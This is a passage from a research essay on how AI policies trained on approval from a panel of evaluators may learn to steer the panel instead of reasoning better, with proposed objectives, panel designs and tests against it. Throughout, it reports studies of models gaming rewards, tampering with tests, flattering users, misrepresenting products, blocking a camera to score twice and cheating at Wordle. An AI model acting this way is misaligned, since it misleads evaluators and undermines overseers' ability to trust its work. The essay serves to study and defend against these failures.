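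Neither reward model could check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and the policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and the two kinds of policy trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer.

Sycophancy didn't increase, however. Both reward models gave about the same score to replies that accepted a user's wrong suggestion as to replies that didn't. If the same holds for people, a flaw won't spread just because a panel overlooks it. The flawed answer also has to score higher than the alternatives, as it does when leaving out a serious objection makes an answer look stronger. These policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn strategies that these didn't.

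In all three studies, a larger model defines what counts as a good answer. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup leaves out the mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. A policy that steers a panel exploits that mismatch, so these experiments may understate how much merit the panel's verdicts would lose.

### When better reasoning is harder to find than better persuasion

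Training can improve merit only if the policy's answers differ in merit. If the policy makes much the same argument every time, selection has little to act on except presentation. When the spread of merit in the illustration is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, merit accounts for only 1% of the gain in the verdict.

This may be true of population ethics. Specialists have argued about the repugnant conclusion for decades, so a policy will seldom find a sound consideration they have all missed, but it can always make its opening paragraph warmer.

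The evidence on when steering becomes likely is indirect. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of the reward gain that wasn't real improvement rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600, which suggests that the policy made the easy improvements first. The share was also larger for policies that started from the weaker of two language models (61% and 66%, compared with 41% and 43% for the stronger). The researchers think the policies that started from the weaker model had less real quality to gain from training.

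*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied policies that could solve programming problems honestly or exploit a flaw in the tests. When the problems were ordered from easy to hard, exploitation took over earlier than under many other orderings. One possible reason is that correct solutions to the hard problems were rare, so training had few to reinforce in place of the exploits.

Programming problems have correct solutions and exploits that a computer can recognise, so this result may not carry over to a panel reading philosophy. The condition also weakens if the policy gets better at finding correct answers, as it did in the disputed reading experiment once it could see the whole passage.

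### When the policy already steers by chance

Training can't reinforce a slant that the policy never produces, but it doesn't need many examples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a slant that works. Over 1,000 training questions, a policy that writes 16 answers to each will produce at least one slanted answer for about 16 questions, and a policy that writes 64 will do so for about 62. On each of those questions, a slanted answer has a chance to score highest.

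*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic puzzles in which they could either find the solution or tamper with the test. When only about 1.2% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed tampering, reinforcement learning amplified the tampering until the models' reward was rising while their real success rate collapsed.

Language models already flatter people far more often than that. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and their views on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time before any fine-tuning, and 80% to 92% of the time after learning to imitate example replies.

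The next stage, training on human preferences, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that human approval doesn't cause most of the problem. However, these models learned from fixed sets of preferences, so we can't infer what many rounds of fresh verdicts would do. The result does mean that a policy may already tend to agree with philosophers before the first panel judges it. Developers could weaken this tendency by removing sycophantic examples from the earlier training data, although agreeing with a philosopher is only one way to steer her.

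### When the policy can identify its evaluators

Some ways of steering work on a few people and annoy the rest. Suppose 2% of evaluators are gameable, and steering raises the reward by 1 with a gameable evaluator and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else.

If the policy steers everyone, it gains 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 per answer on average and loses 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, so steering doesn't pay. Now suppose it can pick out gameable evaluators, correctly flagging 90% of them and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If it steers only the people it flags, then

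- it gains 0.02 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.018
- it loses 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049.

Steering now produces a net gain of about 0.013 per answer. This average is small because the policy flags only 2.8% of evaluators, but with each of those it gains 0.47 on average. The difference between answers would therefore be large in training that compares several answers for the same flagged evaluator.

For steering to be worthwhile, the policy must identify gameable evaluators fairly accurately. If it flags 90% of them, steering becomes a net loss once it also wrongly flags more than about 3.7% of the others. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained was accurate enough when it had user profiles. Without them, it flagged 75% of gameable users and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. At those rates, in a population with 2% gameable users, steering would gain 0.015 and lose 0.098.

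Identifying gameable evaluators also matters less when the weakness is common. With the same gain and loss, steering everyone raises expected reward once more than a third of evaluators are gameable.

Language models respond to information about their readers even when nobody has trained them to exploit it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, so the models weren't only adapting to the current user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that models tended to agree more when they had any kind of context about the user, but mirrored the user's worldview only when the context revealed it. Withholding an evaluator's opinions should therefore make it harder for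 a model to tailor an answer to her, though it may not make the model less agreeable in general.

### When the same panel scores many rounds

Suppose one evaluator favors arguments that start with a family anecdote. If new people judge each round, her preference raises the scores of a few answers in one round only. If she judges twenty rounds, it raises the scores of the same kind of answer every time, and the policy can learn her preference without knowing anything else about her. The evaluators' standards may also change over those rounds.

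In the closest experiment, described in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people, played by another language model. They trained the models on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. Although the training was light and the models had been told to be truthful, harmful behaviour such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

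When real people compared this model's pitches from before and after training, they chose the trained version 56.2% of the time, so the model had learned more than the quirks of its 20 training personas. But El and Zou didn't test whether misrepresentation would have increased less with a new audience each time, so we can't attribute the increase to reusing the same audience.

Models that also learned to predict the audience's written reasons won over the audience slightly more often on average. A deliberating panel would produce plenty of written reasons, which would help a policy learn both what makes a sound argument and which sentences that panel finds moving.

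Repeated rounds also help, because new verdicts correct the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score. Splitting doesn't reduce the part of the selection that goes into independent noise. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the improvement mostly levelled off after three rounds. A reward model that predicts the panel's verdicts more accurately also still reflects the panel's tastes.

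### Why steering might not take hold

Evaluators who notice that an answer was written to steer them may penalize it. In the earlier example, the panel approved a sound answer 60% of the time and a slanted one 75%. If evaluators rejected the slanted answer whenever they spotted the slant, and otherwise approved it 75% of the time, spotting it one time in five would be enough to cancel its advantage.

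Small, regular penalties may work better than rare, severe ones. In some training runs, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers against the true score and fined those that the reward model had overrated. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected fine the same. Other language models preferred the final policy's answers to those from before reinforcement learning 71.4% of the time when 20% of answers had been checked, 67.2% when 2% had been checked with fines ten times as large, and 66.6% when none had been checked.

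A panel on population ethics has no true score to check answers against, so the closest equivalent to a check is a colleague who often points out minor slants. The threat of being caught might also favour steering that is harder to notice. When researchers checked every answer above a known threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, although this could be due to chance.

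Honest habits from earlier training could also persist. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point, and Wang and colleagues think this is why their policies' true scores levelled off instead of collapsing. The penalty also preserves bad habits, such as the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference training. It is unclear how well good habits hold up when breaking them earns more reward. Sycophancy hardly changed in Wang and colleagues' policies, but their reward models neither rewarded nor penalised it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained started with safety training and lost much of its effect within a few rounds.

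Finally, training may end before the policy finds anything to exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, remembered earlier games, and could cheat by looking at the solution. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The models learned within a single session, not through training, so this is only an analogy. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues' recommenders caused extra shift in their users only when the recommenders' accuracy exceeded 60%.

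Developers can't easily predict when steering will become common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and noted when at least half of the policy's answers exploited the tests. Policies that exploited the tests more often at the start didn't always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs of the same training reached it at different times. Generating more answers per problem could make it happen earlier. A policy that seldom steers in its first round could therefore steer often a few rounds later.

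### A small panel of experts

If a developer recruits ten moral philosophers to judge every round, the panel clearly meets two of the five conditions. It scores many rounds, and the policy barely needs to identify its evaluators because they are always the same ten people. If they all read the same answer, the policy can't tailor it to each person, but it can learn what persuades the group. Private follow-up questions would let it adapt to individual members as well.

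The policy probably also meets the condition of sometimes steering by chance, since current language models often agree with a user's stated views on philosophy before anyone trains them on approval. Better reasoning seems likely to be harder to find than better persuasion on old problems like the repugnant conclusion. This is less likely where the policy still makes mistakes that it could learn to avoid.

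Expertise mainly helps people detect merit. Philosophers should catch an invalid step or a missing objection more often than the public, and experts in Cooper and colleagues' dataset agreed closely on at least some critiques. But the order in which philosophers read trolley cases affected their judgments despite their expertise, so they may be good at judging an argument's steps and still be influenced by how an answer arranges its examples.

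Having ten evaluators also helps if their tastes differ. If persuasiveness in the first illustration has a standard deviation of 1 for each evaluator and is independent between them, averaging ten verdicts reduces the standard deviation to 0.32. Choosing the best of 16 answers then raises merit by 0.75 and persuasiveness by 0.30, compared with 0.39 and 1.58 for a single evaluator. But tastes that all ten share don't average out. Philosophers with similar training may have many shared tastes, and a week of discussion could add to them.

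The panel's slowness offers only some protection. If the panel needs a week for each batch of answers, it can complete about fifty rounds a year, which limits how often the policy can learn from fresh verdicts. But between batches, a reward model trained on those few verdicts can score any number of the policy's answers.

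## Training objectives and procedures that reduce the payoff from steering

Developers can reduce the payoff from steering by changing the reward so that influencing the evaluators' minds no longer increases it, or by changing the procedure so that a policy has fewer chances to influence them. Researchers have proved theorems about several reward changes and tested them in small simulations. Most changes to panel procedure are still proposals.

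### Leaving the evaluators' state of mind out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A state can be subtle because people don't agree on how to rank its possible values, as with political beliefs, or because designers don't trust themselves to write the ranking down. A panel's moral views are subtle in both ways, since nobody can specify which views about population its members ought to hold.

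They propose removing the system's incentive to influence the delicate state. This makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling, or even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are pulled in different directions by many influences. There is some reason to doubt that a panel's judgments are stable, since philosophers' judgments about trolley cases changed with the order of the cases even though nobody was trying to persuade them.

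To remove the incentive, developers use a path-specific objective, which counts only an action's effects through permitted causal paths. They first choose a default action and work out what the delicate state would have been after it. They then score the actual action as if the delicate state had that value, while everything else follows from what the system did. In the earlier notation for nested counterfactuals, if B is the delicate state and d is the default, the system maximises E[U(B_d)] instead of E[U].

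In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay where they are now, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, though, it then takes the short way, because it now assumes the person will stay in the river. The agent has no reason to cause the change, but it will take advantage of it. Likewise, a policy trained this way would have no reason to give a panel a taste for warm portraits, but it would write them for a panel that already had the taste.

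Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. They treated the users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it scored each one as if interests had followed a baseline. The researchers tried three baselines:

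- Interests stay as they were at the start.
- Interests change as they would under random recommendations.
- Each user slowly grows keener on their favourite topic.

All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. The simulated users were unstable in the sense defined above, so removing the incentive to change them couldn't keep them from changing.

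### What the cut does to the panel's verdict

In the earlier numerical example, this objective holds the evaluators' state of mind at its baseline, which lowers the slanted answer's score from 0.75 to 0.50 and leaves the sound answer's at 0.60. The policy should now give the sound answer.

The objective stops paying for the portrait but doesn't penalise it, so a policy that already had the habit might keep it.

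This works because the example lets soundness affect the verdict directly, whereas real evaluators have to notice it first, which changes their state of mind. We can therefore split the state of mind into recognition of soundness, with a weight of 0.1, and warmth from the portrait, with a weight of 0.25. Ordinary approval is the same as before, but if we hold the whole state of mind at its value before the evaluators read anything, both answers score 0.50.

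| How the answer is scored | Sound answer | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| State of mind held at baseline, soundness counts directly | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| State of mind held at baseline, soundness counts only through reflection | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the cut removes the training signal along with the steering. A different baseline would shift both scores equally, so training still wouldn't favor one answer over the other.

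The obvious solution is to hold only warmth fixed and let recognition vary, which brings back the values 0.60 and 0.50. To do this, developers have to say which parts of a person's thinking are delicate and then measure them separately. Farquhar and colleagues list both tasks among the limitations of their method, and they call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. Warmth may also affect recognition. An evaluator in a warm mood may be less likely to notice a gap in the argument, and her mistaken belief that it is sound would then count as recognition.

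Even with the right division, developers may be unable to calculate the score, because nobody can observe a panel that has read the slanted answer but has the state of mind a different answer would have produced. Experiments can get around this for a single step. If developers had already thought to test the portrait, they could give comparable panels all four combinations of sound or gappy argument, with and without the portrait, and estimate how much the portrait adds.

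When an answer influences evaluators over several steps, experiments alone generally can't isolate the effect that should count towards its score, however many panels the developers recruit. For example, an answer on Monday may change which follow-up questions the evaluators ask on Tuesday. Those questions may expose gaps in the argument, which should count towards the score, but they may also change the evaluators' values, which shouldn't. To isolate the permitted effect, the same panel would have to ask both the questions prompted by the actual answer and those the default answer would have prompted. Developers can calculate this effect in a simulation by rerunning the same events with one thing changed, but with real people they need further assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

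### Freezing the standard that scores the future

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for training objectives that give a system no reason to interfere with its own reward function. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also reach two switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent turns on both rewards and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

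The first remedy is current-reward optimisation, in which the agent uses its present reward function to evaluate all the future outcomes it is considering. Setting the switches to reward everything therefore doesn't make a future more attractive to the agent.

How an agent expects its future self to behave greatly affects whether it tries to avoid correction. If it takes into account that a changed reward function will change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to seek or avoid the correction. It passes the user in the normal course of its work and then gathers diamonds as intended. However, its behaviour can be inconsistent over time. It might spend a while moving rocks into the goal area, then clear them out after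 the correction.

Developers can train the policy against a reward model fitted to a panel's verdicts from one date, say January, and fit a new one when the panel's standards have changed. The policy then has no incentive to cause or prevent that change. Many developers already get this benefit without trying, because training single answers against a frozen reward model is close to the same procedure. It doesn't help with steering within a round, because January's evaluators had also read the system's answers before they voted.

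The proof also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A panel's standards are not private, since a philosopher whose view of large numbers has changed may publish a paper about it and persuade next year's evaluators.

### Learning a standard without being able to choose it

A policy that never anticipates a change in its evaluators' standards cannot plan for one. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study when a system that does anticipate learning more about its goal can cheat by choosing what it learns.

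"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" uses the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning process riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the reward function depends on the world and not on what the learner does.

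A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the AI's actions leave the expected reward function unchanged. This isn't enough to remove the incentive to steer. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. With or without this change, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the expected reward function is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will make the change.

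Armstrong and colleagues trained simple learning agents in a grid version of the career example. They treated the mother's answer as correct and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers. The ordinary agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own reward but −0.1 by the correct one. An agent with an uninfluenceable reward went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. In another version, where the mother would say "banker", the ordinary agent went to ask for an answer it could already predict, because its reward would be settled only once it heard the answer.

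A policy that can predict how a panel will respond to two reading orders can select the panel's standard by selecting the order, and then satisfy that standard.

One of the two ways to build an uninfluenceable process is direct learning, in which the system treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed standard. If it knows that a portrait won the panel's approval, it should regard that approval as weak evidence that the answer was good, so it gains little by including the portrait. The system needs a model of how the evaluators would vote given each possible true standard. Everitt and colleagues point out that it cannot learn this model from its data, since it never observes the true standard, so the designers must supply it. For population ethics, that would mean supplying much of what they had hoped to learn from the panel. If the model is wrong, the system may also dismiss a genuine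 correction as uninformative.

The other way is counterfactual reward, which scores the system by the reward function people would have arrived at if the system had followed some harmless fixed policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, developers tell a system to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, so the system can write the message itself. If they instead tell it to maximise what someone would have written had they never switched it on, it can still write its own message, but it can't learn anything from that message about the one that determines its reward.

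Both kinds of process leave the system with an incentive to seek information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate people to learn their preferences sooner. The rules also need to be settled in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Earlier we counted developers' ability to change the panel or the rules between rounds as an advantage of approval training. If the system can influence those decisions, it has another way to affect its score.

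### A panel that never reads the system's arguments

Counterfactual reward can be applied fairly directly to a panel of evaluators. For example, developers could recruit people to deliberate for a week on whether adding lives barely worth living improves the world. The evaluators read philosophers, talk to one another and ask for any calculations they need, but they see nothing the system wrote. The developers then score the system's answer against the panel's verdict.

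The system cannot steer this panel, because its answer has no causal path to the panelists' thinking. The method may also take less effort than using an ordinary panel, which has to judge every new answer. This panel deliberates on the question, so one week of deliberation can be used to score any number of answers.

The verdict can score only an answer's conclusion. Suppose 60% of these evaluators conclude that the extra lives make no improvement. An answer that agrees might then get 0.60 and one that disagrees 0.40, whatever their arguments. The policy learns which conclusion to give but gets no signal about how to reason. If developers ask the evaluators to read and score the arguments too, they again expose the evaluators to the policy's arguments, which they were trying to avoid.

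As a compromise, the panel could write down its criteria before a separate group of graders sees any answers. The criteria might require an answer to address the repugnant conclusion and to distinguish a life barely worth living from a miserable one. The graders would check each answer against the list. The policy can still mislead them about whether an answer meets a criterion, but it can't persuade them to replace the criterion. Like natural-shifts reward, this method gives no credit for a consideration that nobody on the panel thought of.

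Developers would also find it hard to keep evaluators unexposed to the system's arguments for long. If its arguments about population reach journals and newspapers, next year's panel will have read them there.

For this reason, unexposed panels may be more useful for a sample of questions than for all of them. Developers could withhold the system's answers on a random tenth of questions, have an unexposed panel settle those questions, and let people read the answers to the rest. If developers trained the system only on the withheld tenth, no answer that anyone had read would affect the reward. Armstrong's earlier proposal, the counterfactual oracle, works on this principle.

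### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, introduced earlier, rewards each step separately and relies on an overseer's approval to supply foresight. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to use one step to set up later ones, and they tested the method in three experiments.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code, although both methods used the same scores. A system that helped a panel draw up its criteria and later submitted an answer would have a similar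 opportunity to make the criteria easy to meet.

In MONA, foresight has to come from the overseer's judgment of a step, not from the step's observed results. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to lend, and it was supposed to ignore nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, information about nationality reappeared in the summaries. For the same reason, they are wary of hindsight feedback for very capable systems. Hindsight helps when the system can't influence the outcome that evaluators see, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation, but if the system helped produce that outcome, the feedback can reward its manipulation.

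"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" ranks several ways of producing approval by expected safety. One of the safest is for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be without watching what follows. Delegating the prediction to a market or a research team lets the system use cleverer plans but adds risks. For example, traders might notice that a summary of a loan application gives away the applicant's nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that this is cheating.

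MONA can't stop steering within a single answer, and its inventors give sycophancy in one reply as an example of what it cannot fix.

Scoring each reply separately helps more when evaluators ask follow-up questions during the week. If a single verdict on Friday determines the reward for every reply, the system has an incentive to use Monday's reply to make evaluators more receptive to Thursday's. Separate scores remove that incentive. Asking for the scores on the spot would bring back hasty approval, but the developers could give Monday's exchange to a second panel and let it deliberate for a week on that exchange alone. According to the MONA paper, approval can even come from an entire research project, as long as it doesn't depend on what the system's action actually led to. Five exchanges would then require five panels instead of one.

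Training a system this way also limits its capability, because it will not learn strategies whose value its overseer can't see, including good ones. The researchers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Similarly, a teacher sometimes asks a question whose point becomes clear only two days later, and a panel scoring that question by itself might mark it down. In early 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

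It is unclear how well MONA works when a trained model supplies the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the third of the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the MONA team's released data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With exact approval, the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with predictions from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

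This tells us little about safety because, as Heath also points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything rarely gets the chance to cheat. The training runs were also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. With longer training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to cheat. A developer who replaces a panel with a reward model faces the same uncertainty on a much harder problem.

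### Changing who judges and what they study

Changes to the procedure are easier to make than changes to the objective, and developers can combine them. None of the experiments described so far has compared such panel designs in training, so what follows is inferred from the conditions in the previous section.

Using new evaluators in each round would remove the advantages a policy gets from facing the same panel repeatedly. But twenty rounds with ten evaluators each would need 200 people, and there may not be 200 specialists in population ethics willing to take part for a week. If developers recruit more widely, they lose some of the expertise that helps a panel detect gaps. They also have to monitor the reward model, which can carry an old panel's preferences into new rounds if it still trains on that panel's verdicts.

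Follow-up questions can undo the evaluators' anonymity. The evaluators could instead send their questions to an intermediary, who would merge similar ones and rewrite them in a standard form before the system saw them. The system would then learn, for example, that someone is unclear about what a life barely worth living involves, but not who asked or how she phrased it. However, the evaluators would no longer get explanations fitted to their own confusions.

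A more promising change is to separate the system's answer from the material that evaluators study. At present, the answer supplies much of that material. Developers could instead have people prepare a reading pack with the main positions, the standard thought experiments and the best objections to each. The evaluators would spend most of the week on the pack and write down what they expect of a good answer before reading the system's. The system would still contribute its arguments, but it would no longer determine most of the examples or the order in which evaluators see them.

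In the numerical example, if studying the pack first cut the weight on the evaluators' state of mind from 0.25 to 0.08, the slanted answer would score 0.58 and the sound one 0.60. Developers could measure whether a pack has anything like this effect before they train on any verdicts. The people who write the pack gain influence over the panel, which is a drawback, but training doesn't reward them for winning approval.

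Developers could go further and have an editor reduce the answer to a plain list of claims and reasons. This would remove the portrait, along with any explanation that needed a vivid example to be clear. It wouldn't restore an objection the policy had left out. Editing also resembles data filtering, which pushed Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot towards subtler ways of misleading users.

A second AI system could argue against the first in front of the panel and point out what the first left out, but both would then earn reward for whatever persuades the panel.

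The developers could also ask the evaluators to vote again later. If the portrait's effect fades by 10% a day, as in the earlier example, the slanted answer falls behind the sound one on the ninth day, and after 30 days its approval is about 51%. A second vote after a month would therefore reverse the first week's result, if the evaluators judged afresh rather than repeating their first vote to seem consistent. But effects as durable as those in Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy beliefs would still be present after a month.

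If developers use the second verdict as the reward, training selects for whatever still sways people after a month, and any conversations in between give the policy more chances to influence them. If developers only use it to check the first verdict, policy updates don't create that pressure. But they also can't use it to decide which version of the policy to keep, because that would create the kind of outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

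### Testing a trained policy for steering

No procedure is certain to remove the incentive, so developers also need to check whether a policy has learned to steer. The tests below are proposals for panels, although some closely resemble published tests.

One test is whether the policy can win approval for opposite answers to the same question. The developers have it argue for "yes" before some panels and for "no" before comparable ones, then ask the evaluators which answer they accept. Suppose 75% of those who hear the case for "yes" accept "yes", and 72% of those who hear the case for "no" accept "no". At most 28% of the second group accept "yes", so the choice of side changed acceptance of "yes" by at least 47 percentage points. Whether "yes" is correct can't explain the difference, because the correct answer is the same for both groups.

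A large swing alone doesn't prove steering, since a hard question can have good arguments on both sides and an evaluator who has read only one side may reasonably be moved. Repeating the test during training is more informative. If the swing grows from 12 points to 47 while expert raters see no improvement in the arguments, the policy has probably become better at persuading but not at reasoning.

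Another test is to plant errors. An editor removes a premise that the conclusion needs, or alters a calculation, and the developers count how often the panel approves the damaged answer. Wen and colleagues' experiments are the closest published version, but they used tasks with known answers instead of planted errors. Philosophical questions often lack known answers, so the planted error gives developers a known fault to check for. If a panel catches a missing premise in 70% of the untrained policy's answers but only 45% of the trained policy's, something in the trained policy's style makes the gap harder to notice. Editors can plant only the faults they know how to make, so this test is better at finding invalid steps than missing perspectives.

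Developers can also test whether the policy has learned to exploit order effects by reordering an answer's examples. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such effects when they reversed the order of short cases. If the panel approves the policy's own order more often than a shuffled one, and the gap widens during training, the policy is probably gaining from the arrangement. Some arguments only make sense in sequence, so the editor should shuffle only the parts that don't depend on one another.

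Developers can test whether an answer is tailored to its reader by changing one fact about the reader and nothing else. The MONA loan experiment used this method. Changing only the applicant's nationality made the decisions of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning much worse, which showed that the model had been using nationality. The decisions of the model trained with MONA hardly changed. Williams and colleagues' pairs of nearly identical user profiles work the same way. For a panel, developers could tell the policy that a question comes from an evaluator who dislikes adding up welfare, then that it comes from one who favours it, and see whether the substance of the reply changes or only the explanation.

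The last test compares panels that have read the system's answer with panels that have not. Disagreement between them could mean that the answer steered its readers or that it taught them something, so the developers need additional groups to tell these apart. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What the panel reads | Share accepting the answer's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | 50% |
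| A plain list of the answer's considerations | 65% |
| The same list plus the considerations it left out | 52% |
| The system's own answer | 75% |

The answer raised acceptance by 25 points, 15 through the considerations it gave and 10 through its presentation. But 13 of the 15 disappear once evaluators hear what the answer omitted, so most of what they seemed to learn from it depended on the omissions. Of the tests, only this one is well suited to catching an argument that is true but one-sided. It also takes the most resources, because it needs four groups of evaluators and someone who knows what the answer left out.

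All these tests lose value if developers train against them. If developers discard every version of a policy that fails and keep training until one passes, they may get a policy that reasons more honestly, or one that steers in a way the tests don't measure. They could reserve some tests for a final check that plays no part in choosing between versions. But if the policy fails that check and they select new versions until one passes, the reserved tests lose value too.
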